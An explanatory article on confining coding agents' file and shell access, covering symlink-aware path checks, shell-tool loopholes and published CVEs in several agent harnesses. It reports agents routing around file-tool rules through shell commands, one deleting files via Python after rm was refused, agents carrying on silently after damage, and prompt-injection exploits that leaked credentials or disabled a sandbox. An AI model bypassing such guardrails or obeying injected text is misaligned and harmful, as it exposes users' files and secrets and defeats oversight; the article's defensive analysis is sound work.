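# Sandboxing an AI agent's file and shell access: path checks, symbolic links, shell metacharacters and isolation

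## What file and shell access does an agent have?

Sandboxing an AI agent means limiting which files it can read or change and which programs it can start. An agent is a language model that acts on a computer by calling tools in a loop. The model outputs a request for an action, a program carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which then outputs the next request. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are the most common kind. They read a project's source code, edit it, run its tests and install the libraries it needs, often on the developer's machine and with the developer's privileges. Some vendors confine their agents mainly with checks in the agent's software that compare file paths and command text with a set of rules. Others rely on limits that the operating system enforces, or use both. These software checks have failed many times.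 *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public security advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about commands that could get past an agent's approval step, 58 of them across ten mainstream coding agents and 113 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

Confinement should prevent fairly ordinary damage, such as an agent overwriting or deleting a file, or leaking a secret such as a password by reading it into a conversation from which it spreads. Sometimes the cause is the model's own mistake. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named with a single tilde (`~`). The shell, the program that interprets typed commands, reads a bare tilde as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that instead. In other cases the cause is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such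 as a web page or a bug report, and the agent follows them. A check that is good enough against accidents may be poor against injection, because a mistake gets past the check only by chance, while an attacker can study the software and look for a gap.

### One tool call, from model to kernel

Suppose that a developer, Ana, keeps a project in `/home/ana/project` and starts an agent there. That directory is the workspace, the project directory in which the agent should work. It is also the allowed root, the directory below which the agent may read or write. One entry in it, `notes.txt`, is a symbolic link (symlink): a file system entry that redirects a path to another path. It leads to `/home/ana/keys.txt`, where Ana keeps her access tokens. Ana has also given the agent an allowlist, which is a list of what is permitted, with all else refused. Hers has four commands: `ls` lists a directory,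 `cat` prints files, `grep` searches them for text, and `git` manages the project's version history. (A denylist works the other way round and permits everything it does not name.)

Ana asks an agent to summarize the project's notes. Her request goes first to the harness, the program that runs the agent's tool calls and applies permission rules to them. The harness sends the model her request and a description of each available tool. The model returns a structured reply that names a tool, such as the one that reads files, and gives an argument, `notes.txt`. Nothing has touched the disk yet. Anthropic's developer guide, *How tool use works*, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". For security, *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) therefore treats the model's reply as a request rather than a decision. The harness decides whether to run the call, refuse it, or ask Ana.

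If the harness runs the call, it calls on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open the file. The kernel follows the link to `keys.txt` and checks whether the user account behind the request may read it. The harness runs under Ana's account, which has permission to read her tokens, so the kernel returns them. The kernel cannot detect that a language model proposed the access. The harness then adds the file's contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which for most products runs on a company's servers. This loop can repeat hundreds of times in a long session.

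Without further measures, only code in the harness can keep the agent's access narrower than Ana's. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user of an operating system and the harness to the kernel that mediates what the user does. A real kernel runs at a privilege level that ordinary programs cannot reach, but in all four agents they tested, OpenClaw and three of its relatives, the code that controlled file access had the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. They did not test coding agents, but Ana's harness has the same arrangement unless something outside it sets a limit.

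### File tools and the shell tool

A harness can reach the disk in two ways. The University of Vermont's guidance for Claude Code users distinguishes the built-in file tools, which run inside the Claude Code process, from the shell tool and the processes it starts.

The harness's programmers wrote the file tools, so they can put a check before every access. A file tool receives the path as a separate argument, and the harness can check whether that path lies below the allowed root. If the root is `/home/ana/project`, a check that compares only the text will accept `/home/ana/project/notes.txt`, even when `notes.txt` is a symbolic link to `/home/ana/keys.txt`, which is outside the root. To catch this, the harness has to check the canonical path, which is the absolute path left after it resolves every symbolic link, "." and "..". Reaching a file outside the allowed root through a path that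 the check accepts is called path traversal. A correct result can also become outdated if the file behind a path changes after the check and before the access, which is called a check-to-use race or TOCTOU (time of check to time of use). These are errors in the check, and a better check can fix them.

The harness has much less control over file access through the shell tool. It receives a line of text and passes it to the shell, which starts whatever programs the line calls for. Those programs open files by asking the kernel directly, so the harness has only the command and its output to inspect. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces the description of such a tool that one harness gives its model. According to that description, `ls`, `cat` and `git status` run without a prompt, the command must start in a directory inside the workspace, and the harness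 does not track which files the command touched. A command that starts in `/home/ana/project` can still name any path on the machine, so the rule about the starting directory does not confine it to the workspace.

All eight coding agents that Li examined pass approved command text to a system shell. A shell is useful because developers, and models trained on their work, write commands that send one program's output to another or to a file. Without a shell, a harness could start a program such as `cat` directly and give it an argument vector, the list of separate strings a program receives when it starts. With a shell, the harness interprets the command text to decide whether to approve it, and the shell then interprets the same text again to run it. The obvious problem is shell metacharacters, which are characters such as `;`, `|` or `$` that a shell treats as instructions, not as text. A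 semicolon ends one command and begins another, so a line that opens with a harmless `ls` may go on to run a different command.

A shell command can expose a protected file without using metacharacters. Suppose Ana's harness resolves links properly and its file tool refuses to read `notes.txt`. The model can still request `cat notes.txt` through the shell tool. `cat` is on the allowlist, so the command runs, the kernel follows the link, and the tokens appear in the output. The file tool's rule doesn't apply to the shell tool. Programs that read files less obviously than `cat` can expose them too. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) lists fifteen routes by which a protected file's contents can reach an agent, including a permitted build step that reads the file and a compiler mode that prints source code instead of compiling it. These routes use ordinary features of ordinary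 tools, though the paper's grading of which safeguard covers which route rests partly on reasoning rather than tests.

### Three guardrails and six products

Zhong and colleagues sort the protections in current harnesses into policies on file tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes.

A file tool's policy allows an access, refuses it or requires the user's approval, depending on the path and whether the access is a read or a write. Policies often restrict reads less than writes. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes an agent that the software company Zup built for its developers. The agent's approval mode requires a person to confirm edits and shell commands but not file reads, because a read cannot modify anything. That reasoning is sound for overwriting and deletion, but reading a file such as Ana's `keys.txt` can still leak secrets.

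A command filter is a rule that examines the text of a shell command and then allows it, refuses it or prompts for confirmation, as Ana's list of four commands does. A harness that uses path checks and command filters without operating-system isolation provides an allowlist sandbox. The word "sandbox" slightly overstates the protection, because every part of it is in the harness.

In an operating-system sandbox, the kernel limits what a process and its children can access, however the command is worded. Containers and microVMs are heavier forms of isolation that go further. A container gives processes their own view of files, network and users but shares the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start fast.

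Shell commands and file tools can have different protections. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the tools that read, edit and write files run outside it under permission rules. A user who turns on the sandbox but neglects the permission rules has protected only shell access.

The table summarizes a comparison by Zhong and colleagues of six harnesses as of March and April 2026. "Asks" means the harness prompts the user to decide. "Fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to rerun it outside the sandbox. The names in brackets are the underlying software. Bubblewrap and Landlock restrict processes on Linux, and Docker runs containers.

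| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Default command filter | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks before writing | asks | about 150 rules | optional (Bubblewrap) |
| Codex CLI | allows | asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 rules | on, with fallback (Landlock) |
| OpenCode | allows | asks | 10 rules | none |
| Gemini CLI | asks before writing | refuses | 75 rules | optional (Docker) |
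| Cursor | allows | allows | none | on, with fallback (Landlock) |
| VS Code Copilot | asks before writing | refuses | 122 rules | optional (Bubblewrap) |

The vendors differed in how much they relied on filters and sandboxes. Cursor let its file tools access any path outside a blocklist, which it enforced on a best-effort basis. It shipped no default filter, so it relied mainly on its sandbox. Copilot had 5,600 lines of filtering code and a sandbox that users had to switch on. OpenCode had ten rules and no sandbox. The number of rules is a poor basis for ranking the products, since even a filter with 122 rules checks only the text of a command.

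Some entries are out of date. According to Li's inventory, by November 2026 Codex combined Bubblewrap with Landlock on Linux, and Gemini CLI used a policy engine with prioritised rules. When OpenCode ran without a person present, it automatically allowed every action that its rules said needed approval. Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default in July.

### What 290 reports show about failures

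Before building a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

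They classed 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm; 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a path of attack; and 83 as weaknesses, flaws with no demonstrated impact. To label causes and effects, they first worked through 100 reports by hand and defined the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, including the first 100 as a cross-check, and they reviewed its output and refined the definitions as they went. They don't report how often the agent's labels agreed with their own, so the smaller differences between categories probably don't deserve much weight.

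Of the 207 incidents and exploits, 44% were unwanted writes, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks of secrets. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project directory. One agent destroyed 110 legal documents by copying the empty placeholders that Apple's iCloud leaves on a disk, mistaking them for the real files, and deleting the originals. Where the reports had enough detail to judge, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent, and in 68% of cases the agent carried on as though nothing had happened.

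The researchers classified all 290 reports by cause, and a report could have several causes. The model contributed to 168 of them. It took a wrong action in 130, failed to follow the user's instructions in 56 and was manipulated by prompt injection in 21. In one injection case, a malicious web page led Google's Antigravity agent to read a file of credentials and send them to an address controlled by the attacker. The agent's file tools enforced a rule against reading that file, so the agent read it with the shell command `cat` instead.

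Harness failures figure in 218 reports, more than the model's own. Three of the causes match the guardrails closely:

- The shell loophole appears in 77. A policy stops a file tool, and the agent does the same thing with a shell command. No attacker has to be involved: in one test on Cursor's forum, five of six models tried to get round a list of protected files in this way.
- Effect-blind filters appear in 52. The filter judges the text of a command, but many commands have the same effect. Codex at one time refused `rm`, the standard command for deletion, even in its most permissive mode, and its agent deleted files through the programming language Python instead.
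- Sandbox misfit appears in 41. Sandboxes blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors, and users responded by turning them off. Some were also too loose inside their own limits. Cursor's let commands read the whole file system, including a file that held a login token for a package registry.

Users' approvals were a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, the "YOLO mode" of the paper's title, typically to avoid repeated prompts.

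The 218 out of 290 (75%) can't be read as a failure rate, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble over those two years. The 218 also aren't all cases in which a guardrail let harm through, since the collection includes feature requests and complaints that an editor asks for permission too often. These are evidence of badly fitting controls but not of lost files.

Comparisons between products are even less reliable. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but the difference may reflect the number of users, the openness of the issue tracker, or where the researchers looked. About half of the 97 are GitHub issues numbered between 32,000 and 36,000, which suggests that the researchers drew heavily on one short stretch of the issue tracker.

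The bias probably differs by type of harm. People notice a wiped drive and post about it, but a stolen token leaves nothing missing from the disk. In the 8% of cases where the victim never found out, the only reports came from security researchers. The 21 cases of prompt injection may therefore understate its share of the real damage, or they may overstate it, because so much of the evidence comes from demonstrations rather than thefts. Li's count of advisories has a similar problem, since OpenClaw's 113 may reflect how many people were searching it for flaws as much as how many flaws it had.

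## Why must a path check resolve symbolic links?

The harness can't tell from the text of a path such as `notes.txt` whether the file is inside Ana's workspace. Symbolic links along the path can change which file it leads to, and the same file can be reached by several paths. To find out where the file is, the harness has to follow the path as the kernel would.

### How the kernel finds a file

According to the Linux man-pages' *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel reads a path one component (the text between two slashes) at a time. It starts at the root directory if the path begins with a slash, and otherwise at the requesting process's working directory. If the first component is an ordinary directory, the kernel looks up the next component there. If it is a symbolic link, the kernel first resolves the path stored in the link and continues from there. The kernel returns an error if a component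 is missing, if the process may not search a directory, or if a component in the middle of the path is a file. It also stops after 40 links, which prevents an endless loop when two links point at each other.

Ana's `notes.txt` is a symbolic link that stores an absolute path, so when the kernel reaches it, the kernel starts again from the root directory. A link in the middle of a path has a wider effect because it redirects every path that runs through it.

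Symbolic links also change the meaning of "..", the parent directory. The kernel takes the parent of the directory it has actually reached, which after a link may not be the directory that precedes the link in the path. Pike (2000), in *Lexical File Names in Plan 9 or Getting Dot-Dot Right*, gives an example in which `/home/rob` and `/home/ken` were links to `/n/bopp/v7/rob` and `/n/bopp/v6/ken`. Changing from `/home/ken` to `../rob` failed because the kernel looked for `rob` in `/n/bopp/v6`. Pike argued that symbolic links had turned the Unix file system from a true hierarchy into a directed graph, in which a file can have several names and ".." is ambiguous.

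### Three checks on six paths

Suppose Ana's workspace also contains a link named `shared`, which points to `/home/ana/team/docs`, a folder she shares with colleagues. She keeps two other items beside the workspace: an earlier copy of the project, `/home/ana/project-old`, and a link named `/home/ana/work` that points to the workspace.

The simplest check is a raw prefix test, which allows any path that begins with the text `/home/ana/project`. A more careful version first removes each "." and each ".." together with the component before it, without looking at the disk, and then tests the prefix. A canonical comparison resolves both the allowed root and the requested path through the file system, then compares the results component by component.

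The table runs six paths through each check. Every path begins with `/home/ana/`, which the table leaves out.

| Requested path | File the kernel opens | Raw prefix | Prefix after removing ".." | Canonical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `project/main.py` | `project/main.py` | allows | allows | allows |
| `project-old/main.py` | `project-old/main.py` | allows (wrong) | allows (wrong) | refuses |
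| `project/../keys.txt` | `keys.txt` | allows (wrong) | refuses | refuses |
| `project/notes.txt` | `keys.txt` | allows (wrong) | allows (wrong) | refuses |
| `project/shared/../plan.txt` | `team/plan.txt` | allows (wrong) | allows (wrong) | refuses |
| `work/main.py` | `project/main.py` | refuses (wrong) | refuses (wrong) | allows |

The sibling directory `project-old` passes the prefix check because its name starts with the workspace's name, `project`. Resolving links wouldn't help, because `/home/ana/project-old/main.py` is already canonical and still begins with `/home/ana/project`. The check has to compare whole path components, so that `project` and `project-old` count as different. Adding a slash to the end of the root before testing the prefix has the same effect, provided the harness handles a request for the root directory itself separately.

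Cleaning the text of `notes.txt` has no effect, because it contains nothing to clean. In the last row, both text checks make the opposite error and refuse a file that is in the workspace, because Ana reached it through another name. This leaks no secret, but people who keep running into such refusals tend to loosen the rules.

### Removing ".." too early

The least obvious case is the path `project/shared/../plan.txt`. Cleaning it as text removes `shared` and `..` as a pair, leaving `project/plan.txt`, which is inside the workspace. The kernel instead follows the symbolic link `shared` to `team/docs`, goes up to `team`, and opens `team/plan.txt`. If the harness checks the cleaned path but passes the original to the kernel, the kernel opens a different file from the one the harness approved.

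If the harness also opened the cleaned path, access would stay inside the workspace in this example, but the agent might edit `project/plan.txt` while the compiler, given the original path, reads `team/plan.txt`. Python's path library doesn't collapse ".." as text because doing so would change a path's meaning. Its documentation, in the copy kept by Chromium, lists symbolic links as one of the reasons.

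Removing ".." and the name before it from the text of a path gives the right result on some operating systems. In *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, which introduces new file functions for the programming language Go, Neil (2025) explains that Windows opens `b` when given `a/../b`, even if `a` doesn't exist, whereas Unix systems follow a link at `a` first. For Plan 9, a research operating system from Bell Labs, Pike and his colleagues defined ".." as the removal of the last component of the name and changed the kernel to match. A check based on that definition would be correct on Plan 9 but wrong on Linux, where the kernel follows the link before it applies "..".

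A single Unix session can mix textual and filesystem handling of "..". Pike found that the Korn shell's `cd` command, which changes the working directory, processed ".." partly as text, so it could reach `../ken` where the kernel's call for changing directory failed. Bash behaves similarly by default. In Ana's workspace, `cd shared/..` in Bash leads back to `project`, but a program that opens `shared/../plan.txt` gets the file in `team`. A harness that tracks the agent's working directory by editing text can therefore record the wrong directory.

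### An algorithm that follows the links

A correct check canonicalises both the root and the target, and compares them by whole path components. The pseudocode below is for a Unix-like system and covers only files that already exist. A request to create a file needs a separate rule because the last component of its path doesn't exist yet and so can't be resolved.

```
canonicalise(path):                      # path is absolute
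    todo  = the components of path
    done  = an empty list                # the resolved path so far
    links = 0
    while todo is not empty:
        name = take the first item from todo
        if name is "" or ".":
            continue
        if name is "..":
            drop the last item of done, if there is one
            continue
        entry = look up name in the directory done
        if entry does not exist:
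            fail
        if entry is a symbolic link:
            links = links + 1
            if links > 40:
                fail
            if the link's text begins with "/":
                done = an empty list
            todo = the components of the link's text, then todo
        else if todo is not empty and entry is not a directory:
            fail
        else:
            append name to done
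    return done

check(root, path, working_directory):
    if path is relative:
        path = working_directory + "/" + path
    r = canonicalise(root)
    t = canonicalise(path)
    if either call failed:
        refuse
    if t has at least as many components as r,
       and the first components of t are exactly r:
        allow, and open t
    otherwise:
        refuse
```

In the earlier example, `project/shared/../plan.txt`, `done` holds `home`, `ana`, `project` when the loop reaches `shared`. Because `shared` links to the absolute path `/home/ana/team/docs`, the loop empties `done` and sets `todo` to `home`, `ana`, `team`, `docs`, `..`, `plan.txt`. After the loop processes `docs`, ".." removes it, giving `/home/ana/team/plan.txt`. The check rejects this path because its third component is `team`, where the root has `project`. Removing an item from `done` is safe because `done` never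 contains an unresolved link, whereas cleaning the text first would remove `shared` before resolving it.

The harness needs to resolve symbolic links in the workspace root as well as in the target path. On macOS, `/tmp` is a symbolic link to `/private/tmp`. If Ana worked in `/tmp/demo` and the harness resolved only the target, every file in her workspace would appear to lie outside it.

Programmers rarely need to write the loop themselves. Python's `resolve()` method follows symbolic links, so it can remove ".." safely (Gale, *Document various options for getting the absolute path from pathlib.Path objects*). The `absolute()` method only makes the path absolute. The two are easy to confuse because both return a path that starts from the root directory.

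Some operations act on a link itself. According to the Linux man-pages, `lstat` reports the properties of a link at the end of a path, whereas `stat` follows it. Deletion also removes the link and leaves its target alone. For a delete tool, the harness should therefore canonicalise the parent directory and leave the last component as it is. Otherwise, if `notes.txt` is a link to `keys.txt`, the check examines `keys.txt` but the kernel removes `notes.txt`.

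### Four published flaws

Anthropic shipped prefix tests in two products. One was the Filesystem MCP server, which gives a model tools for reading, writing and listing files. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools, so the same server can work with Claude Desktop, Cursor and other harnesses. The user names the allowed directories when the server starts.

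In *EscapeRoute*, written for the security company Cymulate, Beber traces the server's prefix flaw to a test of whether the cleaned path started with the text of an allowed directory. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53110 in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. With `/private/tmp/allow_dir` as the allowed directory, the server also opened `/private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials`. The programmers had assumed that any path starting with the allowed directory's text was inside that directory, so an agent could list, read and write in any sibling directory whose name began with the allowed directory's name.

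The flaw in link handling, CVE-2025-53109, is more instructive because the server did resolve links. It obtained the real path, compared it with the allowed directories, and raised an error if the target lay outside them. But the surrounding code assumed that any error at that point meant the file did not exist yet, so it continued the check when it should have refused access. For new files, the server checked only the parent directory, and it used the link's parent instead of the target's. A link inside an allowed directory has an allowed parent, so the server approved the path it had just rejected.

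Beber could read and write any file open to the account that ran the server, not just files in sibling directories. He also got the machine to start a program of his choice, the Calculator, by writing to a folder of instructions that macOS carries out at login. Correcting the prefix test alone would not have stopped this, because a link placed directly in the allowed directory would still have worked. In one test, Claude noticed that a directory did not match the server's list of allowed directories and described this as a possible security vulnerability, but only after the server had opened the directory.

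In Beber's demonstration, a user with few privileges created the directory and the link, and Claude ran on behalf of a more privileged user on the same machine. Most developers' laptops don't have two such users. None of the server operations Beber describes creates a symbolic link, so on Ana's machine the link would have to come from somewhere else, such as an unpacked archive, a cloned repository or the agent's own shell tool. All three are common in coding sessions, so the flaw matters there too, although an attacker needs an extra step.

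Claude Code had the same prefix flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes it as prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison. To exploit it, an attacker had to find or create a directory whose name began with the working directory's name, and also get untrusted text into the model's context. The directory condition is not hard to meet, because names such as `project-old` and `project-backup` are common. The advisory reproduced by GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) credits Beber with this report as well, and adds that Anthropic had already forced users off all versions before 1.0.24, so nobody on a current version was exposed when the advisory appeared in August 2025.

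Claude Code lets a user write deny rules, which name files that the agent may not read. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), the agent could read a denied file through a symbolic link without triggering the rule. The check tested the link's name when it should have tested the target. *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface*, by Terra Security, the company that found the flaw, shows a link called `test.py` that led to a restricted file. A malicious repository could contain such a link, with a comment nearby about a known vulnerability that would give an agent looking for bugs good reason to open the file. The harmless name could also mislead a person asked to approve the access.

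Anthropic had fixed a nearly identical flaw four months earlier. OSV's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source packages, reports that Claude Code versions below 1.0.120 failed to account for symbolic links when they checked deny rules. The 2026 advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-4Q92-RFM6-2CQX* (2026), describes a failure to "strictly enforce" the rules through links. Neither text explains how the two flaws differed. Probably either the first fix missed some route to the file or later work reopened it. Resolving links in one place doesn't guarantee that every tool in a harness uses the result.

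Deny rules are harder to enforce than an allowed root because the harness allows access to a forbidden file if it fails to recognise another name for it. With an allowed root, the same failure only blocks a legitimate request. The path in a rule may also contain a symbolic link, so the harness should canonicalise that path as well as the requested one.

### Which version and which score?

The table gives the fixed versions and the scores assigned through GitHub, which handled all four advisories. The scores use version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10.

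| Flaw | Product | Fixed in | GitHub's score | Other published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-53110 | Filesystem MCP server | 2025.7.1 | 7.3 (high) | none found higher or lower |
| CVE-2025-53109 | Filesystem MCP server | 2025.7.1 | 7.3 (high) | 8.4 |
| CVE-2025-54794 | Claude Code | 0.2.111 | 7.7 (high) | 9.1 |
| CVE-2026-25724 | Claude Code | 2.1.7 | 2.3 (low) | 7.5 |

Official records for the Filesystem server give different first safe versions under an older numbering scheme. OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), which carries the CVE record, lists 0.6.4, while OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) and *GHSA-q66q-fx2p-7w4m* (2025), which carry the GitHub advisories, list 0.6.3. All three list 2025.7.1 as safe, so that is the version to install. Beber reported both flaws on 30 March 2025, Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May, and the patch came out on 1 July.

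The 8.4 is Beber's own figure, from a social media post quoted in *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a page by the security company Intruder. The official records give his two flaws the same score and the same rating on every component. This treats reaching a sibling directory as being as serious as reaching any file on the machine, which is hard to believe, so Beber's ordering seems better. The 9.1 for Claude Code's prefix flaw comes from *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), a page by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, which lists it beside the 7.7. The 9.1 uses the older CVSS 3 scale and the 7.7 does not, so neither score corrects the other.

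The severity scores differ most for the deny-rule flaw, CVE-2026-25724. GitHub rated it the same as the prefix flaw, CVE-2025-54794, on how an attack would happen, but rated the expected damage as low instead of high. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-25724*, from Croatia's computer emergency team, rates the loss of confidentiality as high and gives a score of 7.5. Users write deny rules for the files whose exposure would do the most harm, so GitHub's score of 2.3 probably understates the harm to anyone who relied on one. But 2.3 is the official score, and a company that patches only flaws rated "high" would not have patched this one.

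### Refusing links or resolving them

A harness could avoid much of this by refusing every path that contains a symbolic link. On Linux, the `openat2` call, which opens files with extra restrictions, has a flag that makes the kernel reject any such path. The rule is easy to explain and leaves less code to get wrong.

A rule against following symbolic links would also break many ordinary projects. The JavaScript package manager pnpm builds a project's library folder largely out of symbolic links. Python's virtual environments usually contain a link to an interpreter installed elsewhere on the machine, and repositories that hold several packages often link one to another. An agent that couldn't read through those links would miss code that the program actually runs. Users would probably switch the rule off, as they did with the ill-fitting sandboxes in Zhong and colleagues' reports.

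The Go `Root` type that Neil describes represents one directory. Its operations accept relative paths and follow symbolic links, refusing only those that lead outside that directory. This rule would allow most of pnpm's links but refuse Ana's `notes.txt`. It would also refuse a link to a Python interpreter outside the workspace, unless the user added the interpreter's directory as another allowed root, ideally read-only.

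A path check can also reinterpret links instead of refusing them. The Go library *filepath securejoin* resolves every link as though the allowed root were the machine's root directory. A link to `/home/ana/keys.txt` then leads to `/home/ana/project/home/ana/keys.txt`, which normally doesn't exist. The library expands links before any textual cleaning, for the reason that `shared/../plan.txt` illustrates. Reinterpreting links suits programs that handle a complete file system image, where an absolute link refers to the image's own root. In a developer's workspace it would be confusing, because the agent and the compiler would follow the same link to different places.

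For a coding agent, the best default seems to be resolving links and refusing any path that leads outside the allowed directory. Refusing all links makes more sense for a narrow tool that doesn't need them, such as one that writes a report into an empty output folder. Neil notes that checking only the path's text can be enough when an attacker has no access to the local file system, but an agent working on a cloned repository doesn't meet that condition, because the repository's author chose which links it contains. Even a check that resolves links can become outdated if files change after it finishes.

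### What canonical paths miss

A canonical path contains no symbolic links, but a file can still have more than one canonical path, for example through hard links. A symbolic link stores a path for the kernel to follow, whereas a hard link is a second directory entry for the same file, and neither entry is the original. If someone gives `keys.txt` a second entry at `/home/ana/project/todo.txt`, that path canonicalises to itself and passes the check. The file is then in both directories, so there is no single answer to whether it is inside the workspace.

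Hard links are harder to plant than symbolic links. They can't cross from one file system to another, Linux doesn't allow them to directories, and Git doesn't store them, so cloning a repository can't bring one in. But extracting an archive can create one, and so can an agent with a shell tool. The kernel reports how many names a file has, so a harness could ask for approval whenever a file has more than one. However, pnpm often hard-links package files from a store shared by all of a user's projects, so these requests would appear constantly. Some would be justified, because editing such a file in place also changes it for other projects.

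Letter case causes a different problem. Windows and macOS normally treat `Keys.txt` and `keys.txt` as the same file, while Linux normally treats them as two. Some canonicalising functions return the spelling stored on disk, and others keep the spelling in the request. On a Mac, a case-sensitive deny rule for `keys.txt` may therefore miss a request for `KEYS.TXT`. Converting all paths to lower case fixes the rule on the Mac but creates an error on Linux, where `/home/ana/Project` may be a separate directory that the harness would then treat as the workspace.

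For a deny rule about an existing file, comparing file identities works better than comparing names. Unix systems give each file a number that is unique within its file system. If the requested and denied files have the same number and are on the same file system, they are the same file, even if the second name comes from a symbolic link, a hard link or a change of case. This comparison doesn't work for an allowed root, because a file's number doesn't identify the directories that list it, or for a rule about files that don't exist yet.

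Canonicalising a path does not detect mounted directories. Mounting attaches a file system at a directory, and the directory's path then refers to the attached contents. A bind mount does the same with an existing directory, making it appear in a second place. If an administrator bind-mounts `/srv/payroll` at `/home/ana/project/data`, the canonical path remains `/home/ana/project/data`, because no symbolic link is involved. Go's `Root` doesn't block this because, Neil reasons, creating a bind mount takes administrator privileges and `Root` defends only against what ordinary users can set up. That is sensible for a mount made on purpose, but the administrator must remember that the agent can now reach the payroll files. `openat2` has a flag that prevents crossing mount points, including bind mounts, but it also blocks legitimate ones.

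On Linux a process can also have its own private set of mounts, according to the Linux man-pages, and its own root directory. Containers depend on both. A canonical path is therefore correct only for the process that computed it, so the check has to run where the file access will happen. If Ana's harness runs on her laptop and sends commands to a container, the harness may resolve `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` to one file while the command opens another under the same name.

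## What can go wrong between checking a path and opening it?

Canonicalising a path shows where it leads at that moment, if every part of it exists. Coding agents frequently create files, so the harness often has to check a path whose last part doesn't exist yet. Even a correct result can become wrong before the harness opens the file if another process changes a directory along the path.

### Files that do not exist yet

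Suppose an agent tries to create `/home/ana/project/shared/new.txt`, where `shared` is a symbolic link to `/home/ana/team/docs`. Many canonicalising functions return an error because `new.txt` doesn't exist. The harness can't refuse every such request, or the agent could never create a file. If the harness checks only the text of the path instead, it will approve the request, and the kernel will create the file in `/home/ana/team/docs`, outside the project.

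The harness should instead resolve the nearest existing parent directory, then append the missing names. That gives `/home/ana/team/docs/new.txt`, which the check refuses. The missing names must not include "..", because the harness can't look up the parent of a directory that doesn't exist.

A symbolic link whose target is missing is easier to get wrong. Suppose `draft.txt` in the workspace points to `/home/ana/outbox/draft.txt`, and `outbox` is empty. The usual functions for testing whether a file exists follow links, so they report that `draft.txt` doesn't exist. A harness that therefore treats the path as a new file in the workspace will approve the write, and the kernel will follow the link and create the file in `outbox`. The harness has to examine the directory entry itself, as `lstat` does, and then resolve the link's target like any other path.

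The canonicalising loop given earlier already examines entries in this way. It needs one change, at the point where an entry does not exist:

```
        if entry does not exist:         # this error and no other
            rest = todo without "" and "."
            if rest contains "..":
                fail
            return done + name + rest
```

For `draft.txt`, the loop replaces the link with its target before reaching the missing name. It returns `/home/ana/outbox/draft.txt`, and the check rejects the write.

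OpenClaw had a flaw like the one in the `shared/new.txt` example. It can run an agent's commands in a sandbox and bind-mount host directories into it, after checking each source path. According to GitHub's *GHSA-M8V2-6WWH-R4GC* (2026), the check fully resolved a source path only if the whole path already existed. When the last part was missing and its parent was a symbolic link, OpenClaw compared an unresolved path with its allowed roots and blocked directories. The path could pass both comparisons and lead somewhere forbidden once someone created the missing part. Version 2026.2.24 resolves the nearest existing ancestor and then repeats both comparisons.

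OpenClaw's workspace rule for writes mishandled links with missing targets. OSV's *GHSA-qcc4-p59m-p54m* (2026) describes write paths that the rule treated as inside the workspace although a link could take them outside. The fix follows the link's target through its existing ancestors and refuses the write if the result is outside the workspace. Another advisory, of which OSV's *GHSA-9f79-7pw8-3fj8* (2026) is a withdrawn duplicate, describes how a link to a non-existent file outside the root got past the workspace guard. These similar flaws suggest that OpenClaw checked paths in several places and that its developers had to repair each one.

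### Cursor's fallback

A path can also fail to resolve because the harness lacks permission or because two links point at each other. Neither error means that the file doesn't exist yet, so the harness should refuse access.

Before version 3.0, Cursor's agent resolved the target of a write to confirm that it was in the workspace, but if resolution failed, it used the original path and wrote without asking for approval. MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-50549, describes two ways the agent could cause this failure. It could create a link in the workspace to an outside file that did not exist, or it could remove read permission from the path. In both cases the unresolved path looked like an ordinary workspace file, and the kernel followed the link when Cursor wrote to it.

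The permission trick worked because resolving the path needed a permission that writing to it did not. An agent running under the user's account can usually change permissions on the user's files, so it could make the check fail at any time.

The flaw let an attacker write to any file that the user could change. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), an account by the security company that found the flaw, describes overwriting the helper program that Cursor used to start its sandbox. Later commands ran without the sandbox. The user only had to make a harmless request that led the agent to read the attacker's instructions, for example in a web search result.

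Anthropic's Filesystem server had almost the same flaw a year earlier. In Beber's demonstration, a second user created the symbolic link, whereas Cursor's agent created it itself because of a prompt injection. Ravia notes that a remote attacker normally can't create symbolic links on a victim's machine, which may be why programmers treated this failure as an unimportant edge case.

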